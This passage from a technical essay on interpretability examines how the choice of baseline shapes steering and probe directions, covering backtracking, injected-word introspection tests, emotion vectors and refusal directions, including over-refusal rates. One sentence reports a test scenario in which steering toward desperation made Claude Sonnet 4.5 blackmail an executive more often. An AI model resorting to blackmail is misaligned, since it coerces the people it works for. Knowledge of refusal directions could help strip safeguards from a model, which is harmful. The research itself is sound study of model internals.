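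On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made these behaviors more common, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4o's labels contained some errors.

Including the target passages in the baseline only shortens the vector, as a little algebra shows. Let $\pi$ be the share of the dataset that shows the behavior, $\bar h_T$ the average over that part, and $\bar h_R$ the average over the rest. The average over the full dataset is

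$$\bar h_D = \pi \bar h_T + (1-\pi)\bar h_R$$

Subtracting this from the target average gives

$$\bar h_T - \bar h_D = (1-\pi)\bar h_T - (1-\pi)\bar h_R = (1-\pi)(\bar h_T - \bar h_R)$$

For example, if half of the passages backtrack, the vector is half as long as the ordinary difference in means. *Understanding Reasoning* rescales every vector to the length of the average activation, which removes even this difference in length.

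The vector disappears when $\pi$ reaches 1, because the target set and the dataset are then the same. When a behavior occurs nearly everywhere, there are few passages to contrast it with, so the direction becomes hard to estimate. The paper leaves out deduction for a related reason, arguing that it is too basic to any language model for steering it to make sense.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a related loss with conceptors, filters that keep several directions instead of one. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, they built a filter from positive reviews and measured how much of the difference between positive and negative reviews it preserved in a held-out domain. It preserved 78.1% when they first subtracted an average over both kinds of review, but 52.3% when they subtracted the average of the positive reviews alone.

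The formula is exact only if both averages give each passage the same weight. *Understanding Reasoning* computes the target average by combining the labeled tokens within each chain and then averaging over chains. A chain that backtracks once therefore counts as much as one that backtracks ten times, so the formula holds only approximately.

### When the average comes from another corpus

The derivation also depends on the baseline being the dataset that the target passages came from. Suppose a researcher takes the backtracking passages from reasoning chains but subtracts the average over web text, $\bar h_W$. Adding and subtracting $\bar h_D$ gives

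$$\bar h_T - \bar h_W = (1-\pi)(\bar h_T - \bar h_R) + (\bar h_D - \bar h_W)$$

The last term is the difference between reasoning chains in general and web text. It will usually point in some other direction than backtracking.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose only two features matter, backtracking and the style of step-by-step reasoning. Passages that backtrack average (1, 3), the other passages in the chains average (0, 3), and web text averages (0, 0). If a tenth of the passages backtrack, the average over the chains is (0.1, 3). Subtracting it from the backtracking average leaves (0.9, 0), which lies entirely along the backtracking direction. Subtracting the web average instead leaves (1, 3), whose cosine with that direction is only 0.32.

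This second direction is nearly useless for finding backtracking within a chain. If the two features are at right angles and have length 1, a backtracking passage scores 3.16, any other reasoning passage scores 2.85, and web text scores 0. A cut-off halfway between the target set and the web text would flag all reasoning as backtracking. Steering with this direction would mostly add reasoning style, which may go unnoticed in a model that is already reasoning.

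The genre vectors also contain the style the stories share, because GPT-3.5 wrote the stories and the baseline text came from the web. Using the average of the stories in all three genres as the baseline would have removed that style. But the fantasy vector would then also contain "not science fiction" and "not sports", because with equal numbers of stories per genre it would be two-thirds of the difference between fantasy and the average of the other two genres. The web-text baseline mostly avoids this.

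### What remains with the right corpus

Subtracting the full-dataset average removes whatever all the reasoning chains share, but the direction still includes anything that tends to accompany the behavior. Uncertainty is a likely example, since a model often expresses it just before backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning*, the vectors for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderately positive cosine similarity.

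In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a backtracking vector of this kind in more detail. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and took activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. They measured backtracking by how often the model wrote "wait" and "hmm", and adding the vector made both far more frequent. As a control, they added the overall average activation, which had much less effect, so the vector was not just pushing the model further along the offset its activations share.

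Ward and colleagues also computed the vector from the original Llama-3.1-8B, before reasoning training, by running that model on the same chains. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both made the reasoning model backtrack. Neither made the original model backtrack, so they suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that the reasoning model learned to use as a cue.

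The direction worked poorly as a probe. It was present throughout the model's reasoning, including where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The researchers suspect that the direction is one of several cues that together trigger backtracking. The baseline is another possible explanation. Subtracting the average of ordinary text may leave doubt or difficulty in the direction, which would then also be present in many passages where the model never changes course. Subtracting the average of passages that express doubt but don't lead to backtracking would help distinguish the two explanations.

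## Isolating one entity by subtracting similar entities

Passages that express doubt without backtracking are similar to passages that backtrack. Similar examples are easier to find when the target is a named thing, such as London, or one member of a category, such as sadness among the emotions. A researcher can list other cities or emotions, put each one into the same prompt, and subtract their average activation from the target's.

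### One template, many words

Let $t(w)$ be a fixed prompt with the word $w$ in its slot, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the comparison words. The direction for $w$ is

$$v_w = h(t(w)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(t(u_j))$$

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models to build vectors for 50 random words, including "dust", "aquariums" and "secrecy". The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the word, and the activation came from the last token before the model's reply. The baseline was the average activation over 100 other words, including "desks", "gondolas" and "patience".

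The prompts differ by only one word, so subtraction cancels the effects of the request's phrasing, the chat format, and the model's general tendency to explain something. Whatever distinguishes "dust" from the average comparison word remains. This can include traits unrelated to its meaning, such as the word's rarity, because they can't be averaged out with only one target prompt per word.

Lindsey first used pairs of prompts, such as one in capital letters and a control. Such pairs were hard to produce in a controlled way, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, for the same prompt. A fixed template largely avoids this problem.

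### Testing what the word vectors contain

Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a word vector, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. A trial succeeded only if the model reported noticing something before mentioning the word, and then named the right word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no vector, it never reported an injected thought.

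An easier test gives clearer evidence about the vectors themselves. Lindsey added a vector while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it what word came to mind. A second model matched the answer to one of ten words, only one of which was correct. All the tested models did much better than the 10% expected by chance, so the vectors carry information about their words. However, the nine wrong options came at random from the same varied list, so a vector that represented only winter weather could still produce a correct match for "snow" when the other options included "trumpets" and "denim".

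The vectors also worked for reading activations. When Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, their activations at some layers moved towards the aquarium vector. The shift was smaller when the models were told not to think about aquariums, but still larger than for unrelated control words.

A model's ability to notice a vector is much weaker evidence of what the vector represents. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 noticed reversed word vectors about as often as ordinary ones, but the words it named, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. Lindsey points out that a reversed vector has no obvious meaning here, since the baseline is an average over many prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that large open-source models could often tell that something was unusual without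 reliably identifying the word. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Training can close much of this gap. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) built vectors with the same "Tell me about" prompt and 152 neutral baseline words, then trained seven open models to report them. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts absent from its training data and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. It could get those names only from the vectors, so most of the vectors must contain enough information to identify their concept.

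### The comparison words set the category

Lindsey's 100 comparison words are mostly objects, materials and features of nature, with a few abstractions and no people or countries. Lindsey also built vectors for 50 famous people, 50 countries, and 50 each of verbs, concrete nouns and abstract nouns. The paper doesn't specify whether Lindsey used the same baseline for all of these. If so, the vector for Albert Einstein would include whatever distinguishes people from objects, and the vector for Ireland would include being a country.

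This could affect the comparison between categories. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". An abstract noun may lie further from an average dominated by objects, which would make its vector longer. If the strength setting multiplies each vector's length, as seems likely, the same setting would add a larger vector for abstract nouns. Subtracting the other 49 words on each list, and rescaling the vectors to equal length, would help show how much of the ranking comes from the baseline.

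A few words, such as "justice" and "chairs", are both targets and comparison words. As with a full-dataset average, this overlap only shortens the vector, here by 1%.

### Emotions as members of a category

Emotions make a more closely matched comparison group. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of these emotions, such as nostalgia, have no clear opposite, but each can be compared with the other 170.

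For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a hidden letter, for a total of 1,200. It was told not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so that the direction would not simply represent a word. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

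The stories for all the emotions had the same topics and the same author, so subtracting the other emotions should largely cancel both. The 2023 genre vectors, by contrast, kept GPT-3.5's storytelling style because their baseline was web text. Subtracting other emotions also removes what emotional stories have in common, such as a character who feels something strongly.

Even so, the vectors sometimes responded to properties unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, many of them about programming or factual questions. They found the principal components, which are the directions along which these activations vary most, and kept enough of them to explain half the variance. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, at right angles and of length 1, the cleaned vector is

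$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v$$

The projection removes a property altogether if it varies a lot in neutral text, even if the emotional stories and the neutral dialogues have the same average amount of it. Subtracting the average over neutral text would instead remove neutral text's typical amount of each property. The projection could therefore also remove part of an emotion, for example if cheerfulness varied widely among the neutral dialogues. It made readings less noisy from token to token, and the main findings held without it.

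The resulting vectors were most active on text that showed the matching emotion, in a large collection of documents separate from the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, then scored the activities using Elo, a rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector on an activity's tokens raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) reproduced the core findings about identifying the vectors and their correlation with preferences, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller open model.

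A concept direction also depends on where the researcher records activations. In dialogues, the direction for an emotion taken from the speaker's own turns was nearly orthogonal to the one taken from the other speaker's turns. Targets and comparison examples should therefore come from the same kind of position, and a direction found at one position may not work at another.

### Why minus calm has a meaning

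Reversed emotion vectors seem to have clearer effects than reversed word vectors. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, subtracting the "calm" vector or adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common. The tokens that the "calm" vector suppresses most include "desperate" and several swear words.

The baseline helps explain this. When the comparison group is the whole category, the vectors for its members sum to zero:

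$$\sum_{e} v_e = \sum_{e} (\bar h_e - \bar h) = 0$$

After subtracting the average, a feature that is positive in some of the vectors must be negative in others. Many emotions have rough opposites, so the average lies between pleasant and unpleasant emotions and between intense and quiet ones. Moving opposite to the calm vector therefore leads past the average, towards intense and unpleasant emotions. No word in Lindsey's list is the opposite of "aquariums", so moving opposite to that vector doesn't lead towards any particular concept.

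If a category has only two members, then $v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_2)$ and $v_2 = -v_1$. This is the usual contrast between opposites at half its length, so subtracting a clean opposite is the special case where the comparison group has one member.

However, the average over the emotions isn't necessarily neutral. The list of 171 contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones. Suppose 100 of them have a pleasantness of −1, 60 have +1 and 11 have 0. The average is then −0.23, and subtracting it adds 0.23 units of pleasantness to every vector, including those for the 11 neutral emotions. The shift cancels when a researcher compares two emotions, but it means that a score of zero doesn't reliably show that a text is emotionally neutral.

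### Unrelated text as the baseline

To find a direction for a category such as "animal", a researcher should average over many animals and subtract things that are not animals. This needs no opposite if, as Park et al. (2024) suggest, being an animal is a vector of roughly fixed magnitude. The subtraction then leaves that vector, and the differences between animals such as dogs and herons mostly average out. Similar members are the wrong baseline here because they all contain the same vector, so subtracting other animals from "dog" would remove it.

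Unrelated text also suits concept detection. AxBench takes its concepts from labels for sparse autoencoder features, such as references to Java interfaces. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) says that AxBench's negative examples, which are texts without the concept, are for training and testing concept detection. These examples are a reasonable choice for deciding whether a text mentions Java interfaces, but they help little in distinguishing an interface from other parts of a Java program.

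The difference in means does poorly at steering. The table shows scores reported by Sun and colleagues, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector written by a second network (HyperSteer, simplest version) | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

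In HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues train a network to turn a description of a concept into a steering vector. They left out negative examples because they only wanted to steer, and the simplest version still did at least as well as ReFT-r1, which uses them. A vector trained to produce the desired text doesn't seem to need a baseline.

These scores don't show how much of the weakness comes from the choice of negatives, since the methods differ in many other ways. Xenos and colleagues changed only the baseline in their comparison on the same benchmark, so their results are better evidence that the negatives matter.

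### Empty prompts and placeholder names

A researcher can also leave the slot in the template empty. Subtracting this baseline removes the template, but the direction keeps everything about the target, including its category and the fact that the prompt names a topic. The blank prompt that Turner and colleagues used for weddings worked well for steering, where keeping the whole concept is useful, but it would do little to separate a wedding from a christening.

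A placeholder name is a closer match. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that work out what a codename stands for. In one task, the training data gives distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and real cities, without naming the hidden city. After training, Gemma 3 12B could sometimes name the city and answer other questions about it. Training a single vector, added only at the codename's tokens, could have a similar effect.

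Wang and colleagues compared this learned vector with the difference between the real name's activation, such as that for "London", averaged over many uses, and the activation for the codename, "City 12345". Adding this difference at the codename also worked well in early layers, as expected, because the result is roughly the activation for "London", and later layers can then treat the token as that city. In later layers, the change may come too late if other parts of the model have already used the codename's original activation.

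Yet the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with these differences. The plotted comparison is for a related task, where codenames stand for numerical functions such as dividing by four. In that task, a learned vector was no closer to the difference for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors learned in separate training runs for the same function were also quite unlike each other.

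The low cosine is therefore poor evidence that the codename was a bad baseline. Several quite different vectors can evidently make the model treat a codename as the right function, so requiring a match with any particular one is too strict a test. Success in early layers also doesn't show that the difference isolates London. "City 12345" shares the word "city" with its target, but the direction still contains much of what makes London a real, famous, European capital. A difference like this works well for replacing the codename, but it may be a poor detector of London among other capitals.

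### How wide the comparison group should be

Texts about the target alone usually aren't enough to identify what sets it apart. In a study of sentiment in two Gemma models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the ten main directions in the activations for one side, such as positive sentences, captured only about 10% of the squared length of the positive-minus-negative vector. The ten main directions for both sides together captured at least 95%. Isolating the target requires a comparison group, and how broad that group is determines how much of the target's category stays in the direction.

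Suppose that three features matter: being a city, being a European capital, and whatever is particular to London. Each is a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other two. London is (1, 1, 1), Paris is (1, 1, 0), Chicago is (1, 0, 0) and a teapot is (0, 0, 0). The table illustrates the trade-off by showing how these four score on the direction for London.

| Comparison group | Direction | London | Paris | Chicago | Teapot |
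|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0 |
| World cities, a tenth of them European capitals | (0, 0.9, 1) | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Other European capitals | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With everyday objects as the comparison group, a cut-off halfway between London and the objects would be 0.87, and the probe would classify Paris as London. Subtracting the narrowest group avoids this error, but it also removes "city" and "European capital", which are part of what London is.

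For steering, the best width depends on what the model is writing about. Adding the narrowest direction to a text about Paris gives (1, 1, 1), which is London. Adding it to a text about teapots gives (0, 0, 1), a combination that no ordinary text has, so the effect is hard to predict. The direction built from everyday objects turns the teapot text into (1, 1, 1), but it turns the Paris text into (2, 2, 1), which has too much city and capital. A good steering baseline should therefore resemble the text that the vector will change, which is one reason the codename worked.

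The number of members is a separate choice from the width of the group. If each of $n$ comparison entities has one unit of its own feature, all at right angles, and the category cancels, the direction is

$$v = f_{\text{target}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j, \qquad \cos(v, f_{\text{target}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

The cosine is 0.71 with one comparison entity, 0.91 with five, 0.95 with ten and 0.995 with a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the first ten, which fits the pattern Xenos and colleagues saw in steering scores.

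Subtracting the average of a wide group can leave in much of what the members of a subcategory share. Among the 171 emotion vectors, two directions account for 41% of the variance, and they roughly match how pleasant and how intense people rate each emotion. "Furious" and "irate" therefore still have much in common after the average over all emotions is subtracted. Subtracting the average over only other kinds of anger would separate them better, but the resulting direction may only weakly make a model sound furious. In the speech model described earlier, removing what several emotions shared stopped the anger direction from working.

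Comparing the target only with its relatives can also hurt detection, because the researcher never compares it with ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues, including some where the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. It classified 39% to 83% of new examples correctly, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. The comparison group can't fully explain this, because the 171 emotion vectors also came from comparing emotions only with one another, and they did pick out the right passages. The classifier may have learned quirks of its training dialogues.

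## Choosing a baseline for refusal

The closest baseline for a refused request is a similar request that the model answered. The standard refusal direction uses a more distant baseline, the average activation on harmless instructions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted this average from the average on harmful instructions, using activations from the end of the prompt. Adding the resulting direction made models refuse even harmless requests. Much of the later work on refusal starts from the same contrast.

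Harmful instructions ask for something dangerous, and the model is usually about to refuse them. Harmless instructions have neither property, so the direction between the two sets confounds harmfulness with refusal.

### Four groups of prompts

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones, a mistake called over-refusal. These exceptions make it possible to separate harm from refusal because, together with the ordinary cases, they give four groups.

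| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "How do I break into my neighbor's house?" | "Write a nasty rumor about my coworker" |
| Harmless request | "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | "How do I boil an egg?" |

In this invented example, activations have only two features, harm in the request and refusal, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Refused harmful prompts average (2, 1) and answered harmless prompts average (0, 0). Answered harmful prompts average (1.8, 0), slightly less harmful than the refused ones. Refused harmless prompts average (0.3, 1), because a word like "kill" makes them look a little harmful. The table shows the direction a researcher gets by subtracting each other group's average from that of the refused harmful prompts, and how all four groups score on it.

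| Baseline | Direction | Cosine with refusal | Refused harmful | Answered harmful | Refused harmless | Answered harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered harmless | (2, 1) | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Answered harmful | (0.2, 1) | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Refused harmless | (1.7, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0 |

The standard baseline, in the first row, produces a direction that mostly represents harm. A probe with a cut-off halfway between its two sets, at 1.12, would classify answered harmful prompts as refused and refused harmless prompts as answered. A researcher who tested the probe only on refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts would miss these errors, because it classifies all of those prompts correctly.

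With answered harmful prompts as the baseline, the cut-off is 0.86 and the probe classifies all four groups correctly. With refused harmless prompts as the baseline, refusal cancels out and only harm remains. This suggests that a direction built this way would not reliably induce refusal, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such a direction did not.

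A researcher can also use only harmless prompts, subtracting those the model answered from those it refused. In the example, this gives (0.3, 1), whose cosine with refusal is 0.96.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The example assumes that a model represents harm and refusal as separate features. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models receive the user's instruction inside a template, which adds a few formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template.

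At each position, they averaged the activations over refused harmful prompts and, separately, over answered harmless prompts. They then checked which average the answered harmful prompts and the refused harmless prompts were closer to. At the end of the instruction, most of these prompts were closer to the average that matched them in harmfulness. At the end of the template, most were closer to the average that matched them in whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

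Zhao and colleagues then built two directions. The harmfulness direction is the average over harmful instructions minus the average over harmless ones, at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average over refused instructions minus the average over answered ones, at the end of the template. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two was about 0.1. The low cosine alone is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts, since the directions come from different tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal when they came from different speakers' turns.

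Steering doesn't distinguish the two directions well either, because both can induce refusal. At the best layer in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction induced refusal much less often.

The most convincing evidence comes from a question that reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. After each instruction, the model was asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that judges a request harmful should therefore reply with a word of agreement. For harmless instructions, the unsteered model says "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

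Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless prompts tended to produce "Certainly", so an unchanged answer doesn't mean the direction has no effect here. It pushes the answer the opposite way from the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction may partly represent a negative reply, whether "No" or "I can't help with that".

The token position where activations are taken therefore matters as much as the prompts. The standard contrast between harmful and harmless prompts should capture mostly harm at the end of the instruction and more refusal at the end of the template. Using the later token may give some of the benefit of a better baseline, although the two sets of prompts still differ in topic and wording at both positions.

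### Drawing both sets from harmful prompts

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the baseline that did best in the example. Their method steers a model towards refusing a harmful request and then offering a safe alternative. To get the refusal direction, they take the average over harmful prompts that the unsteered model refuses and subtract the average over those it answers. They reason that both sets of prompts contain harmful content, so it should largely cancel.

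They don't compare the harmful-only baseline with the standard one. They report that their refusal signal separated harmful prompts from math problems more consistently than two earlier signals, but for that comparison they built the signal from harmful prompts and harmless instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the harmful-only baseline works.

The method also needs to leave harmless requests alone. Kwon and colleagues steer only when the average cosine between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction is above zero. If both sets of prompts are harmful, the subtraction doesn't determine whether harmless prompts score above or below zero. The offset that all activations share can have a positive or negative cosine with the direction, which raises or lowers every prompt's score. So the cut-off needs checking on harmless prompts even if the direction is good.

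Their second direction has an even more closely matched baseline. They give the model the same harmful prompts with two system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). One asks for a short refusal with a reason and a safe alternative, and the other asks for only a short refusal. Both ask the model to refuse, so the difference should represent the style of a refusal. The difference also includes the wording of the system prompts, so they check how sensitive the result is to paraphrases.

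### Why answered harmful prompts are a biased sample

The harmful prompts that a model answers are atypical. They may be milder than the ones it refuses, or the model may have failed to recognize the harm. If a model refuses whenever its estimate of a prompt's harm passes some threshold, the harmful prompts it refuses will always have a higher average estimate than the ones it answers.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this bias can be large. They used the reading at the end of the instruction to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and tested this method on harmful prompts that each model had answered. It classified 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen 2. They set the cut-off at zero for simplicity, and a different cut-off could change these shares. Still, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 seem to have represented more than 40% of these prompts as harmless.

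In the invented example, suppose that half of the answered harmful prompts read as harmless, so the group's average is (0.9, 0) instead of (1.8, 0). Subtracting this average gives (1.1, 1), and the cosine with refusal falls from 0.98 to 0.67. This is still better than the standard baseline's 0.45, but more than half of the direction's squared length now comes from the harm component.

The refused set and its baseline may also differ in topic. If a model refuses most questions about weapons and answers most questions about risky medical treatments, the direction will include "weapons rather than medicine". A harmless question about the history of the crossbow could then score high, even though both sets consist of harmful questions.

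One way to reduce the bias is to match the prompts before subtracting. The researcher would score every harmful prompt for harm at the end of the instruction, then keep only the refused prompts that have an answered prompt with a similar score, ideally on the same topic. The remaining prompts would be borderline cases, where the model treats similar requests differently. Matching leaves fewer examples, and the answered harmful group is often small to begin with. One labeled set of XSTest prompts used in a later study had 161 refused harmful prompts and only 32 answered ones.

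### The four groups in a real model

That study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), measured several contrasts among the four groups in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, using activations at a template token just before the reply. The table compares the cosines between these contrasts with those from the invented example's original numbers.

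| First direction | Second direction | Measured cosine | Cosine in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.28 | 1.00 |

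The second row is the clearest sign that the standard direction isn't a general refusal direction, because the contrast between refused and answered harmless prompts is almost at right angles to it. Joad and colleagues conclude that it is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

The third row is more surprising because its two directions have a cosine of 0.28, even though both compare refused with answered prompts while holding harm roughly constant. They should be almost identical if there were a single refusal feature and harm were the only confound. Random noise can't explain much of the difference, since repeated estimates of the harmless contrast had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another.

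There are at least two possible explanations, and the cosines can't distinguish between them. The model may represent refusing a harmful request differently from refusing a harmless one. Or the prompts in each pair of groups may differ in other ways, such as alarming words, topic or length, that outweigh what the refusals have in common.

The result also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the template, refused harmless prompts look more like refused harmful ones than like answered harmless ones. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues used other models and prompts. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, it seems unsafe to assume that reading at the end of the template removes harm from the direction.

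Some evidence suggests that a better-matched harmless baseline helps. XSTest consists of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that share much of their alarming wording, so subtracting the harmless ones should remove the effect of that wording. When Joad and colleagues built the standard contrast from XSTest, its cosine with the contrast from harmless prompts alone was 0.39, compared with 0.10 when they used their large general pool. However, the refused prompts also differed, and the figure varied by about 0.11 between samples.

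### Eleven kinds of refusal and one harmless pool

In their main experiment, Joad and colleagues asked whether different kinds of refusal have the same direction. They collected 11 kinds of prompts from four datasets. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Two concern things a model can't do, such as transcribing audio or having a body, and two are requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last kind comes from XSTest.

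Each direction used 32 prompts of one kind and 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes were the most similar pair, at 0.92, and incomplete requests and XSTest were the least similar, at −0.06. New samples of the same kind of prompt gave almost the same direction, with average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the differences between kinds are not sampling noise.

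Ten of the 11 directions share a baseline, a pool of harmless prompts from a dataset called WildGuardMix. Only XSTest has its own. Sharing a baseline makes directions look more alike, because each one contains the same minus term. Suppose that two kinds of refusal, $a$ and $b$, have one unit each of their own feature and nothing in common, and that the harmless pool has $\beta$ units of some feature $g$ that neither of them has. With all the features at right angles,

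$$v_a = f_a - \beta g, \qquad v_b = f_b - \beta g, \qquad \cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range, even though the two kinds of refusal share nothing. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the cosine is 0.2. With a separate, unrelated baseline for each kind, it would be 0.

The directions would probably differ more without the shared pool, so the pool doesn't undermine the finding that they differ. But it weakens the argument that they share a common core of refusal. The ten directions with the same harmless pool have an average cosine of 0.59 with one another and 0.38 with the XSTest direction. A shared baseline would produce this gap, but the different prompts in XSTest could also explain it.

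The individual cosines suggest another effect of the pool. Two of the safety directions cover broadly similar requests, but one was built with prompts from WildGuardMix and the other with prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. The four kinds of prompts that aren't about safety also come from CoCoNot. The CoCoNot safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for those four kinds, compared with only 0.24 for the WildGuardMix direction.

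This is probably because the pool matches only one dataset. Subtracting WildGuardMix prompts from other WildGuardMix prompts cancels the dataset's style, but subtracting them from CoCoNot prompts leaves the difference between the two datasets in all five CoCoNot directions. Joad and colleagues point out that the dataset isn't the main influence, because the CoCoNot safety direction is still closer to safety directions from other sources than to the other CoCoNot directions. But the dataset does seem to add a good deal of similarity unrelated to refusal.

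### Why steering hides the difference

Although the directions differ, Joad and colleagues found that adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. They tested each one on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. As the steering got stronger, the model refused more of the harmful prompts and more of the harmless ones.

At the strongest setting, Gemma refused nearly every prompt, including harmless ones, so we can learn little from the close agreement there. Differences can be easier to see at a weaker setting. The table shows some results at a strength of 30, where all the directions have the same length.

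| Kind of prompt behind the direction | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (CoCoNot) | 99% | 56% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% | 82% |
| XSTest | 95% | 65% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 95% | 38% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% |

The directions mostly follow the same trade-off. However, the first three rows have almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, while their over-refusal rates range from 56% to 82%. With 100 harmless prompts, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

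We should expect similar steering effects even if some of the baselines are poor, because any direction that contains some refusal will induce it at a high enough strength. In the invented example, a researcher would need 2.24 units of the standard direction to add one unit of refusal, compared with 1.02 units of the direction built from answered harmful prompts. That much of the standard direction would also add two units of harm, which in some models induces refusal too. So a direction can be very good at making a model refuse and still be a poor measure of refusal.

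The content of the refusals is more revealing. Joad and colleagues asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction from requests that treat the model as human, the model answered that an AI isn't capable of stealing. With the direction from incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand the question, even though the question was clear.

They also had another model classify the reasons given in 25 steered refusals for each direction. In Gemma, the reason was a lack of ability in 100% of refusals with the first direction and an unclear request in 76% with the second. The match was weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen. Safety was the most common reason in both models with the direction from requests that treat the model as human, at 48% of refusals in Llama 3 and 64% in Qwen.

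These reasons remain in the directions because the harmless requests being subtracted are neither incomplete nor about the model's body. To separate refusal from incompleteness, a researcher would need a baseline of other incomplete requests that the model tried to answer.

### When both sets change with the dataset

Researchers often take both the refused and the answered prompts from a single safety dataset. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) compared seven such datasets. They suggest that the best source is the data that taught the model to refuse, so they used Tülu-3-8B, an open model with published training data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a control because none of the datasets is known to be part of its safety training.

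They took 256 prompts from each dataset, 128 where the recorded response was a refusal and 128 where it was an answer. They scored the resulting direction from 0 to 1 for how reliably it could shift a model between refusing and answering.

| Dataset | In Tülu's training data | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
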